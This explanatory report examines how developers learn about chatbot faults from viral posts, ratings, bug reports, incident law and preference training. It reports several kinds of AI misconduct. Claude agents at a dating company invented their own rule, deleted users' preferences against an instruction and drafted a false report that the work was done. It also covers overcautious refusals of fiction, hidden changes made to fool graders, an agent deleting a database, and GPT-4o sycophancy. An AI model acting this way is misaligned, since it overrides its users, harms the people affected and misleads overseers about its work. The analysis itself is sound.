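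Arbus replied that the comparison was not side by side, because the Neon session had started from Claude's work. If he is right, the second assistant had a first attempt to learn from, and readers cannot tell from the pictures which assistant is better. Astropulse later wrote that inference, the step in which a finished model produces its output, ran 1.6 times faster after he removed Claude's changes from other projects. The speedup may well be real, but revising a program often makes it faster, whoever wrote the first version.

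Jake Kozloski posted the most detailed evidence. His complaint about skin-tone preferences came from an audit in which he asked Neon to check the code of his dating company, Keeper, for sabotage. After many people asked for proof, he published a timeline drawn from Claude's work logs, the company's chat messages and its code history. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) goes through the timeline in order.

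On 20 October Keeper's head of machine learning told Claude to keep every preference about looks unless it made the results less accurate, and Claude agreed. An hour later one of its helper agents labelled ethnicity a "protected trait" and set it aside by default. Half an hour after that, another helper added skin tone. On 22 October Claude told an engineer that members' skin-tone preferences would stay. A review agent then recommended leaving the decision to a human, but the agent fixing the code deleted the preferences anyway.

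On 19 November Claude drafted a message telling the head of machine learning that every preference was in. Eleven minutes later it noted that one in seven of the members it had sampled had no usable preferences about looks left. The next day a different agent applied the rule to a new task. By Keeper's count, about 6.5% of the members who had described the looks they wanted lost those preferences entirely. The code threw out a whole preference if any part of it mentioned skin tone, so a member who had asked for light skin and blue eyes lost the preference for blue eyes too.

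Kozloski called the change silent. Crémieux, one of two people he had invited to check the logs, disagreed. On 22 October Claude had told the engineer that the fix would drop the preferences, and this also appeared in one line of the summary sent with the code. Nobody at Keeper noticed. Kozloski answered that the company ships about a million lines of code a week and that only an automated program had read them all.

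The logs are good evidence that Claude broke an instruction and then drafted a false report to the person who gave the instruction, but much weaker evidence that it planned to harm Keeper. Claude mentioned the deletion in the summary for reviewers, which someone trying to hide it would be unlikely to do. The same rule also removed preferences about features that Keeper's matching model did not track, such as freckles, which suggests that the rule was partly ordinary data cleanup.

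Anthropic's explanation, that the models were overcautious about rules they had made themselves, fits the Keeper logs well, since one agent invented a rule and others treated it as if a person had set it. According to Soha's *Điều Anthropic thừa nhận về Claude*, Arbus added that Anthropic had seen the same behavior in its internal work and in models, including Opus 5.5, without the restrictions on AI research it had built into Fable 5.2. Keeper's records list Opus 5.5 as co-author of the change, so those restrictions are unlikely to be the cause there. Still, "overcaution" understates the problem when a model tells a manager that his instructions have been followed and they have not.

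### Audits and apologies as evidence

Several accusers relied on a second model to find the sabotage, and their wording probably shaped its answers, since a model asked to find problems in a large body of code will generally find some. Kozloski told Neon to look for "subtle sabotage by Anthropic models". A programmer called Wappy asked Neon to find where Claude had added unnecessary guardrails and "nonsense", and it classed 142 of 413 changes as security theatre.

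A fairer audit would hide who wrote each piece of code and mix Claude's work with that of other models and people. If Neon found as much sabotage in the other code, we would learn little about Claude. In one of the posts, Youssof Al Toukhi, who makes mobile games, blamed Claude for writing 58 unwanted policies into his game, one of which had broken ad tracking for 60% of his test players. But his own screenshot attributed about 40 of the 58 to AI agents and the rest to teammates or to defaults that nobody had built yet.

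Other people asked Claude itself about its behaviour. One user pressed it about the Keeper story until it wrote, "That was sabotage of that user, full stop," though it added that it could not confirm or rule out a motive. Drew Breunig, the founder who had pointed out that chatbots nearly always apologise, argued that asking a model about its own behaviour proves nothing, and thought that questioning one after a frustrating session was a poor way to find faults.

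He is probably right, because a model writes its explanation from the conversation so far, which by then includes an angry accusation. In a fresh conversation about Keeper, the model has only what the user has pasted in. The same applies to an earlier X post by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Gizmodo reports that a coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 apparently deleted his company's main database and then produced an abject confession. The lost data was serious evidence that something had gone wrong, and the confession added almost nothing to it.

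Breunig's argument does not apply to everything a model writes. Keeper's helper agent labelled ethnicity a protected trait during the work, before anyone had complained, and the code then changed accordingly. That is a record of what happened, but it does not prove why it happened.

### Why so many people believed it

The hidden safeguards that Anthropic put into Fable 5 in June 2026 made the accusations easier to believe. According to the system card of 9 June, the safeguards targeted some research on building language models, and worked by altering the prompt or adjusting the model itself. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

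Researchers were furious, and in Fortune (2026) Nathan Lambert called it appalling to lose access to the best models for his work in such an underhand way. Anthropic apologized the next day and promised to make the safeguards visible. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes a widely read blog on AI, welcomed this but would have preferred the company to drop the whole category of refusals. Requests that trigger the safeguard now go to another model, and the user sees a notice.

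The safeguard affected only three requests in 10,000, but because it was hidden, anyone whose machine-learning code behaved oddly after June had reason to wonder whether Claude had done it on purpose. Anthropic also left the original system card on its website without noting the change, and in November people were posting it as proof that the company still sabotaged their work. Breunig, who gave little weight to the chatbots' confessions, also said that Anthropic had lost the trust of people working at the frontier of AI.

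Guillaume Verdon, an entrepreneur who posts as Beff Jezos, asked Anthropic to publish benchmarks or audits by outsiders showing that Claude does not sabotage machine-learning research. The request was sensible, because without such evidence users have only screenshots and the company's denial on X. A tester could give Claude and its rivals the same research tasks from the same starting point, and have the results scored by people who do not know which model did the work.

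### Tone, laziness and other old complaints

Most public complaints are less dramatic. In July 2026, a columnist wrote in Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* that Claude had become preachy and suspicious. It had refused to help with a short story in which aliens deliver lost writings that cast doubt on religious claims, even after the columnist explained repeatedly that this was fiction. Claude agreed when the columnist used the same prompts in a new conversation.

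That last detail is more useful to a developer than the complaint, because it shows that the refusal was partly a matter of chance. Measuring it would require running the same request many times. The article also included a poll for Claude users on whether the chatbot was pushing back harder, and 631 people voted. The poll is nearly useless as a measure of how common the problem is, because the voters were readers of an article about it.

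The programmer Bram Cohen, in *Why Is Claude Turning Into An Asshole?*, was more precise about when the trouble began. He thought Claude had become argumentative with Opus 4.7, improved a little with Opus 4.8 and become insufferable with Fable. He cited the opinion of an older model, Opus 4.6, as support, but that evidence has the same weakness as Neon's audits. He also put the same question to both Fable and Opus 4.6, which is a good start on a real test because only the model changes.

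OpenAI has received similar complaints about ChatGPT. People publicly mocked its flattery before the company withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025, and users objected to its patronising tone before the release of GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026. The timing does not show whether public posts or other feedback persuaded the company, because people who complain on Reddit can also press thumbs-down.

Complaints that a model has got worse are harder to interpret. In December 2023 many users wrote that GPT-4 had become lazy and was leaving work unfinished. OpenAI replied on X that it had not changed the model since 11 November, but that model behaviour could be unpredictable and it was looking into the problem. Some people put such complaints down to fading novelty, because users impressed by a new chatbot can overlook faults that they notice later. Chance also plays a part, since the same prompt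 can get a good answer one day and a poor one the next.

Public complaints about Claude in August 2024 and August 2025 sounded very much alike. Anthropic investigated both times and found nothing widespread in the first case and several bugs in the second. A developer therefore has to investigate this kind of complaint, because it cannot judge one by its wording or by how many people agree with it.

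### Who posts, and which posts spread

The people who post about a chatbot tend to use it heavily. De Freitas makes this point about his Reddit sample, and it applies even more to the sabotage accusations, which came from people who had run Claude's agents on large projects for weeks. At a company that ships a million lines of code a week, a rare fault has many chances to appear and few people are there to catch it. Someone who asks for a recipe twice a month is unlikely to see such a fault, or to post about it if they do.

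The evidence is also limited by language. *What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, another study of grief over chatbots, relies mainly on public, English-language Reddit posts, which a summary on OpenAI's forum lists as a limitation. News coverage can hide this problem. The Vietnamese site Soha and the Swedish site Realtid, in *Användare hävdar att Claude försöker sabotera*, both covered the sabotage story, but they retold the cases of Schirano and Kozloski and added none from their own countries. To a developer counting articles, the complaint would have appeared to be spreading around the world, although the evidence was still the same few American posts.

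How far a post spreads also depends on how shocking people find it. Keeper's case combined race, dating and a machine that did not follow instructions, and one person mocked Kozloski for complaining in public that Claude would not help him build a skull-measuring app. If the rule had removed only the freckles, hardly anyone outside the company would have heard of it. A developer can use the 3 million views of Schirano's post to gauge how worried people may be, but not to estimate how many had the problem.

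Viral posts also prompt similar posts. Astropulse ran his test because he had seen the earlier accusations, and other developers soon asked Neon to audit their own code. Some of them may have found real faults they would otherwise have missed. But each person had been told what to look for and what to call it, so ten such posts are weaker evidence than ten from people who noticed the same thing independently.

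Benchmark scores in a post can mislead when the post doesn't say how the tests were run. In April 2026 users shared a benchmark in which Claude's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. TechDefused reports that Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the two runs had used different sets of tasks, and that the change was modest on the tasks they shared. Claude Code's defaults had changed by then, so the complaint that Claude had got worse was partly right, even though this benchmark was poor evidence for it.

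Fake posts are harder to assess. Rivals have a motive to disparage a competitor's product, and a language model can write a thousand complaints in different voices for very little money. Schirano and Kozloski used their own names and described their own work, so lying would have put their reputations at risk. Whoever ran the many accounts that replied with similar stories had much less to lose. Without access to the platforms' records, an outsider usually cannot tell a real customer from an automated account, and there is little public evidence on how common fake complaints about chatbots are. A developer, however, can ask for a session ID, which a made-up customer will not have.

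### What public posts do well

Public posts give developers feedback quickly. Anthropic reversed its policy on hidden safeguards a day after publishing it, sooner than any survey or planned evaluation would have produced a result. The people posting were reacting to what they had read in the system card, and few of them can have noticed any change in Claude's answers. People can therefore post objections to a decision before it has had time to do much harm.

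Public posts are also outside the developer's control. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that Claude Code users complained for weeks in spring 2026 while Anthropic's messages implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. A company can ignore a private bug report without anyone else knowing, but Stella Laurenzo, then a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, posted her analysis of Claude Code sessions on GitHub under her own name. Other customers could read it, check it against their own sessions and, if Anthropic did not answer, ask why.

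The greatest strength of public posts is probably that they let users compare cases. Someone who gets a strange answer cannot tell on their own whether the prompt, the settings or the model caused it. During the same weeks, users on X, GitHub and Reddit exchanged prompts and test results to work out what had changed. People who send private reports cannot do this, because only the developer sees all the reports.

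Readers also correct one another. Calcraft found the flaw in the benchmark, and Crémieux found the lines in which Claude had mentioned the deletion. Both corrections made the complaints more accurate without any work by Anthropic. They may not have reached as many people as the original claims, so a developer that reads only the most popular post will often miss the reply that would help most.

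## Ratings and reports that users send

Ratings and reports go straight to the developer, whereas a post on Reddit helps only if somebody at the company sees it. The conversation is usually attached, so an engineer can read what the assistant wrote. But very few users send ratings or reports, and those who do may not be typical.

### What each channel delivers

The simplest channel is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked the answer, but not whether it was false, rude, far too long, or correct but unwelcome. A written comment such as "It invented the second reference" gives an engineer something to check, though many people will press the button and leave the comment box empty.

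Bug reports work better for faults that develop over a long session. In its 2025 postmortem, Anthropic asked people to report problems in Claude Code with the /bug command, which they could type without leaving the program. Programmers are used to filing bug reports and often explain what they expected to happen, which someone using their phone to ask about a rash is much less likely to do.

A developer can ask users for feedback through a survey inside the product, which shows a short question during or after a session, such as whether the answer helped. Because the developer chooses whom to ask, it can survey a random selection of users and ask again some of those who ignored the question. People can still dismiss it, and someone who is busy or angry may be quicker to do so.

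Some reports are legal requests. In Gemini, Google's chatbot, a menu under each answer includes the option "Report legal issue". According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), people can use it to ask the company to correct false personal information in an answer, a right under laws such as the EU's data protection regulation.

Customer support also receives complaints about behaviour, mixed in with account and billing questions. A support agent has to recognise that "it agrees with everything I say" may describe a fault in the model and tell someone who can look into it. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says the company may also use support conversations to improve its models if the user has left training switched on.

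### What a rating sends to the company

When a user gives a thumbs-down, the developer receives the conversation as well as the rating. The terms differ between companies, as a comparison with Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* shows. The table covers consumer accounts.

| Product | What the company receives | How long it keeps it | May it train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Anthropic) | The whole conversation, with the user's custom styles and preferences | Up to five years | Yes |
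| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | The whole conversation | No period given | Yes, even if the user has opted out of training |
| Gemini with Keep Activity off (Google) | The feedback and the last 24 hours of chats, with uploads and data from connected apps | Up to three years | Yes |

Google's Keep Activity setting lets the company save a person's chats and use them to improve its models. With the setting off, Google normally keeps chats for 72 hours and does not train on them. But if the person sends feedback, Google collects up to a day of their chats, and specially trained staff review them.

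Sending a day of chats with a report can help an engineer find a fault that began in an earlier conversation, but it can also expose far more than the user meant to share. A person who complains about a recipe in the evening may also be sending Google a conversation about a medical test from that morning.

Anthropic's copy of the conversation leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user pasted it into the chat. If Claude misreads a spreadsheet in someone's Drive, the investigator may see the wrong total but not the numbers in the spreadsheet. Anthropic also removes the user's ID before it uses the feedback, and does not combine the feedback with the person's other conversations. These protections are sensible, but they probably make it hard to tell whether fifty thumbs-downs came from fifty people or from one.

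OpenAI's rule may surprise people who have opted out of training, because one click makes an exception to the opt-out for the whole conversation. But the rule also lets the company see some conversations from these users, who are not in its random samples.

Business customers have different terms. The business version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company does not train on their conversations by default, but may do so when somebody sends a rating or bug report. The owner of a Team or Enterprise plan can switch off the rating buttons for everyone. In OpenAI's Playground, where programmers try out its models, the thumbs-down button appears only if the account owner has allowed it. OpenAI says a person who presses it can then share the conversation so far, including uploaded files.

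Hospitals and law firms have good reason to keep feedback buttons off, so ratings may give developers the least information about work where a mistake would do the most harm.

Anthropic (2026) lists user feedback and bug reports among the training data for Claude Haiku 5.5 and says the data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include them too. It does not say how much of the data they make up. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, which scores the company's disclosures about the earlier Claude 4 models, gave it no credit for naming the sources of its user data, because it was unclear which products the data came from. Someone who reports a fault therefore has no practical way to find out whether their conversation later helped train a model.

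### How few people rate an answer

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, measured how often people used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in Cider Chat, an assistant built into the software that Google's engineers use to write code. They randomly selected 372 engineers who had each made more than ten requests over nine weeks in the spring of 2025. These engineers sent about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations.

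Users rated about 200 answers (0.6%) in about 120 conversations (2%), or roughly one rating for every two people over nine weeks. Conversations with any ratings had 1.7 on average, so these are not 200 independent opinions.

The researchers think people have little motivation to interrupt their work to send feedback. Everyone in the study worked at Google and used an internal tool, so members of the public may behave differently, but the same reason would apply just as well to a student finishing an essay.

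The study mainly set out to test another source of feedback, the user's next message. Someone who writes "Thanks, that fixed the build error" has in effect rated the previous answer. The study used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to label each message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, except the first message in each conversation, which had no previous answer to rate.

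The model often mistook pasted error messages for anger. So when it labelled a message negative, the researchers used a second prompt to separate the person's own words from the error text, then had the model label only the person's words. They turned the labels into numbers from −1 to 1 and averaged them for each conversation.

This method could score 67% of conversations, while only 2% had ratings. Most of the scored messages were neutral, so this comparison overstates the method's advantage. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% were positive. Together, these still outnumbered the ratings by more than 13 to one, which would give a developer many more examples to look at.

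The other third of conversations contained only one message from the user. Some of these users presumably got what they wanted while others gave up, but the method cannot distinguish between them.

To check the labels, two of the researchers read 50 messages from each category and labelled them by hand. The software's labels matched theirs 75% of the time. Agreement was highest for negative messages, at 85%, and lowest for positive ones, at 69%. The researchers also examined the 32 cases in which an answer had a rating and the user's next message was not neutral. The rating and the message's label agreed more often than chance would explain, but 32 cases are too few to show how closely the two are related.

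The software matched the researchers on 75% of neutral messages. If that means a quarter of the messages it called neutral expressed a feeling, the software missed more reactions than it found, because neutral labels were about nine times as common as the others. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model even in 2025, so a developer could probably do better now.

Users whose messages were more negative in one four-week period were slightly less likely to use Cider Chat in the next. The correlation was only 0.15, so negativity accounted for about 2% of the variation in who came back. Negative conversations were longer, at about ten turns compared with four for neutral ones. That could be because struggling users have to keep trying, or because a long conversation gives people more chances to lose patience.

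Reading messages this way needs no button, but it still measures what people think of an answer. As Nam and colleagues point out, a user can be annoyed by a correct answer or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. People also differ in how they talk to software, so a user who thanks it for everything may be no happier than one who types curt corrections all day.

### Why 69% thumbs-up can mean 90% satisfied

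A developer can summarise its ratings as a positivity rate, the share that are thumbs-up. If satisfied users are more or less likely to rate than dissatisfied ones, a rate of 69% does not mean that 69% of users are satisfied.

Suppose a share q of users is satisfied. A satisfied user gives a thumbs-up with probability a, and a dissatisfied user gives a thumbs-down with probability b. Thumbs-ups then come from a share qa of all users and thumbs-downs from a share (1 − q)b, so the positivity rate is:

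qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

If a chatbot has 100,000 users, 90% of them are satisfied, and 0.5% of the satisfied users and 2% of the dissatisfied users rate it, it gets 450 positive and 200 negative ratings, so about 69% are positive. Another chatbot with the same number of users could have far more dissatisfied users and get exactly the same ratings, if different shares of each group rated it.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
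|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 90,000 | 69,231 |
| Share of them who rate | 0.5% | 0.65% |
| Thumbs-up | 450 | 450 |
| Dissatisfied users | 10,000 | 30,769 |
| Share of them who rate | 2% | 0.65% |
| Thumbs-down | 200 | 200 |

A developer who sees 450 thumbs-ups and 200 thumbs-downs cannot tell which of the two chatbots it has, because both would come out at 69% thumbs-ups. Collecting more ratings would not help, because it would reduce only the random error, from about 3.5 percentage points either way with 650 ratings to almost zero with a million.

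To estimate the share of satisfied users from ratings, a developer needs to know how likely satisfied users are to rate compared with dissatisfied ones. The ratio of thumbs-ups to thumbs-downs equals the ratio of satisfied to dissatisfied users multiplied by a/b, where a is the share of satisfied users who rate and b is the share of dissatisfied users who do. Chatbot A has nine satisfied users for every dissatisfied one, but the satisfied users are only a quarter as likely to rate, so it gets 2.25 thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down, which means 69% of its ratings are thumbs-ups. If satisfied users were instead twice as likely to rate, the same 69% would mean that only 53% of users were satisfied.

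A survey of randomly chosen users can supply this missing number. If 90% of them say they are satisfied but only 69% of button ratings are positive, dissatisfied users are about four times as likely as satisfied ones to press the buttons. The developer could then use that ratio to correct its ratings, as long as nothing changes how people use the buttons. Enough people must answer the survey, since those who ignore it may differ from those who respond.

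Unhappy users may be more likely to speak up. In Google's study, negative messages were about seven times as common as positive ones, although this could also mean that the assistant often did badly. The researchers suggest that users write more complaints because they need to explain what is wrong to get a better answer, but gain nothing by writing praise.

Even without the correction, a developer can learn from changes in the positivity rate as long as a/b stays the same. If satisfaction with Chatbot A fell from 90% to 85%, its positivity rate would fall from 69% to 59%, which correctly shows a decline but doubles its size. A manager who took the ten points literally would overreact, though that is probably better than missing the decline.

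The trend becomes unreliable when people change how they use the buttons. A redesign might make the thumbs-down easier to reach, or a viral post might prompt more complaints. If dissatisfied users of Chatbot A became twice as likely to rate, its positivity rate would drop to 53% even though no one had become less satisfied.

The positivity rate can also rise because dissatisfied users leave. If half of them left Chatbot A for a competitor, there would be 100 thumbs-downs instead of 200, and the rate would rise to 82%. Google's study found a weak link between negative messages and leaving, which suggests that this can happen, though probably on a smaller scale.

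A change in who uses the product can have a similar effect. Suppose 80% of programmers' ratings and 60% of students' ratings are thumbs-ups, and each group sends half of the ratings. The overall rate is 70%. If students send three quarters of the ratings once term starts, the overall rate falls to 65%, even though neither group's rate has changed. A developer can detect this by calculating each group's rate separately, but only if it knows which group each rating came from.

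### Faults that nobody reports

Ratings and reports depend on users knowing when an answer is bad. People often ask a chatbot about things they do not know, so they have trouble recognising a convincing false fact. Someone who asks when a treaty was signed and gets the wrong year may even press thumbs-up.

The number of reports a fault produces depends on how often it occurs, how often people notice it and how often those people report it. Suppose that in a million conversations an assistant insults the user 1,000 times and states a convincing falsehood 10,000 times, and that 2% of people who notice either problem report it. If 90% of people notice the insult but only 2% notice the falsehood, the developer gets 18 reports of insults and four of falsehoods. A developer who ranked the two problems by number of reports would put the insults first, although the falsehoods were ten times as common.

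Planned tests can measure some faults that users would rarely notice. In one test, Anthropic asked its models factual questions in 41 subjects without letting them look anything up, and marked each response as right, wrong or declined. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave more right answers than Sonnet 5 but also slightly more wrong ones, so it must have declined less often. Users who could not tell right answers from wrong ones would mainly notice that the new model answered more often, and might rate it higher for that reason alone.

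In other tests, Anthropic gave Claude programming tasks whose answers it could already access, for example in a newer version of the same software, and measured how often Claude used the answer without telling the user. The user would receive working code and so have no reason to complain.

In another test, Anthropic took records of training sessions in which Claude had changed code and hidden the changes from the system that graded it, then asked the model to summarise its work. Sonnet 5.5 mentioned the hidden changes in 96.2% of its summaries. A person who relied on a summary that left them out would not know there was anything to report.

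These tests show how often a model does something a user could miss, but not how many users would miss it. A developer could measure that directly by giving volunteers answers with known errors and counting how many of the errors they reported.

Users can't notice some faults because each user sees only their own conversations. If a chatbot wrote better speeches for one political party than for the other, a supporter of either party wouldn't have the other side's speech to compare with theirs. Anthropic tests for this with 1,350 pairs of requests for the same thing from opposite sides. Without the instructions that Claude gets on its website, Claude Sonnet 5 treated both sides similarly in 86.2% of cases and Sonnet 5.5 in 97.9%.

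A fault can also go unnoticed until long after the conversation in which it began. Keeper, the dating company, took about a month to discover that Claude had deleted some of its members' preferences. The members could not report the fault through Claude's feedback buttons because they were not its users. People who receive an email, a diagnosis or a rejection letter that somebody else wrote with a chatbot can't use its feedback buttons either.

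Drug regulators have dealt with a similar problem for decades. In many countries, doctors and patients can report suspected side effects to them, and researchers have compared those reports with more thorough counts. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir's 2006 review of 37 such studies found that the typical reporting system missed about 94% of side effects.

In Google's study, the company's engineers sent about 2,500 messages that the software labelled negative, but rated only about 200 answers. Even if every rating had been a thumbs-down on an answer that provoked one of those messages, more than nine in ten such answers would have gone unrated. The comparison also leaves out annoyance that the engineers didn't express and faults they didn't notice.

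### What the law requires

The law only requires developers to collect reports about the most serious of these faults. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to meet these duties, and its *Safety & Security Chapter*, from the European Commission, covers what companies do after a model goes on sale.

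Companies that sign the chapter promise to keep gathering information about what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what effects it has. Measure 3.5 gives examples of how to do this, including end-user feedback, anonymous reporting channels, incident forms and monitoring of public forums or social media. Companies have to consider these examples but do not have to adopt them all.

The chapter is stricter about serious incidents. Under Measure 9.1, companies must also review sources such as news reports and social media posts, and tell users about any direct reporting channels. If their model led to someone's death, even indirectly, they must report it to the authorities within 10 days of learning of the model's involvement, or within 15 days for serious harm to a person's physical or mental health.

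These duties concern what the Act calls systemic risks, meaning harm on a large scale. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to between five and 15 companies. Harmful manipulation is one of the risks, so the rules could cover a chatbot that manipulated a great many people, but probably not one that flattered them a little or talked about goblins.

Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral have signed the whole code. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta signed nothing. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the AI Act.

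The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The EU has postponed its separate rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, but not the duties on general-purpose models.

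The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. In some of them, it asked companies how they monitor models already on the market, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. People can also report problems to the Commission instead of the developer. It has opened one tool for complaints about breaches of the Act and another for whistleblowers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. A complaint has to allege that a company broke the law, so the complaints tool can't replace thumbs-down ratings.

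California has a narrower law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Developers who train a model with more than a set amount of computing power must publish a way for people to contact them when they release the model. The law does not require developers to reply or to count the messages they receive.

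SB 53 also lets members of the public report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal for confidential reports. Developers must report such incidents within 15 days of discovering them. They must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

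Very few complaints about a chatbot would qualify. The law covers deaths or injuries that result from loss of control of a model, or from theft of a model's weights or tampering with them. It also covers harm from a catastrophe, defined as a single incident in which a model acts in certain ways, such as helping to make a biological weapon, and which kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

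The episodes in which early versions of Claude Mythos Preview hid forbidden actions from Anthropic come closest to that last kind, though whether they showed so great a risk is debatable. A conversation that contributed to one person's suicide could fall under the EU's ten-day deadline, but it would probably not count in California unless the developer had lost control of the model.

New York and Illinois have frameworks similar to California's. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes how to sort incoming information about incidents as one of the choices California still has to make. California's law already favours companies' reports over the public's, because the state must review reports from developers but may choose whether to review those from everyone else. From 2027 the state will publish yearly summaries of the incidents it has reviewed, so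 a public report that officials never review will not appear in them.

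## When ratings are used to train and choose models

Developers also use ratings to train new models and to decide which version to release. Both uses rely on better answers getting better ratings. But people tend to like answers that agree with them, so ratings can reward sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them at the expense of the truth or their interests.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

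Late in training, a model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and likely to please users. Users cannot rate millions of practice answers, so a developer can train a second model, called a reward model, on old conversations and their ratings to predict how users would react to a new answer.

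Suppose a chatbot can answer a question about a business plan frankly or agreeably, and the answers are otherwise equally good. Of the people who rate the frank answer, 82% give it a thumbs-up, compared with 84% for the agreeable one. With enough ratings, the reward model learns to score the agreeable answer slightly higher.

At first only 10% of the chatbot's answers are agreeable. For each prompt, the developer has it write four answers, keeps the one with the highest score and trains the chatbot to write more like it. A frank answer wins only if all four are frank, so if p is the share of agreeable answers before a round, the share among the winners is:

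1 − (1 − p)⁴

That gives 34% after one round. If the chatbot learns to match the winners each time, the share reaches 81% after two rounds and 99.9% after three, even though users still prefer agreeable answers by only two percentage points. Because the highest score wins by any margin, a tiny advantage can have the same effect as a large one.

In real training, scores are noisy, other reward signals may favour frankness, and developers usually penalise a model for drifting too far from its starting point. These factors slow the change, but they can prevent it only if they outweigh the preference.

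If the developer also uses ratings to pick the winner of an A/B test, the ratings can favour the same trait again. If training has made a model good at pleasing raters, it will probably do well in that test, so the test gives little protection against faults that the ratings caused.

### How people rate answers that take their side

The best evidence that people prefer sycophantic answers comes from three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight turns.

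Participants rated the quality of the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher. After the live chats, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated their likelihood of using it again 13% higher. On a seven-point scale, they felt about one point more in the right and about half a point less willing to apologise or put things right. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one.

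The researchers asked everyone, so the preference did not come from who chose to rate, and surveying users at random would not remove it.

The size of the effect is harder to interpret. According to the study's 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some participants may have been reacting against the criticism as much as enjoying the support. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments also do not show how people would rate tactful disagreement, which is probably what a developer would want. Nobody established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been correct to believe they were in the right.

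Making the chatbot sound less friendly would probably not solve the problem. In one of the experiments, the researchers varied the chatbot's tone as well as its verdict. A warm, informal style made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of ratings contributing to sycophancy. In its postmortem of 2 May 2025, OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the ratings had probably amplified the shift toward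 sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless one at a time could do this together. Suppose frank answers start with a three-point lead over flattering ones in the combined score. If the ratings signal or the memory change alone cuts that lead by two points, frank answers still win. If both do, flattering answers lead by one point. OpenAI did not publish the real weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much each change contributed.

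In the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) used interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to reconstruct how the company decided to release the update. Engineers made many candidate versions and gave the few with the best intelligence and safety scores to some users in an A/B test. The winning version was known inside the company as HH. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

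OpenAI's planned tests generally looked good too, but its pre-launch tests did not include one for sycophancy. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, and the company had told its models in writing to avoid sycophancy. Anthropic had had a test for sycophancy since 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

The two accounts differ on how clearly staff had warned the company. OpenAI says some expert testers had doubts, but nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be accurate if the Slack discussion never became a formal test result. But if the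 Times is right, OpenAI launched HH despite a fairly specific warning.

Both accounts agree that users' positive reactions in the test outweighed the testers' doubts. OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call".

The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained about the flattery. One asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which OpenAI recognised as a possible danger to mental health. Late on Sunday, the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

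The people in the A/B test had liked the same model. They may have differed from the people who complained, but they also saw fewer of its responses. Someone in the test saw ChatGPT praise their own idea, which might have deserved the praise. After the release, people could compare screenshots and see that ChatGPT praised almost everything.

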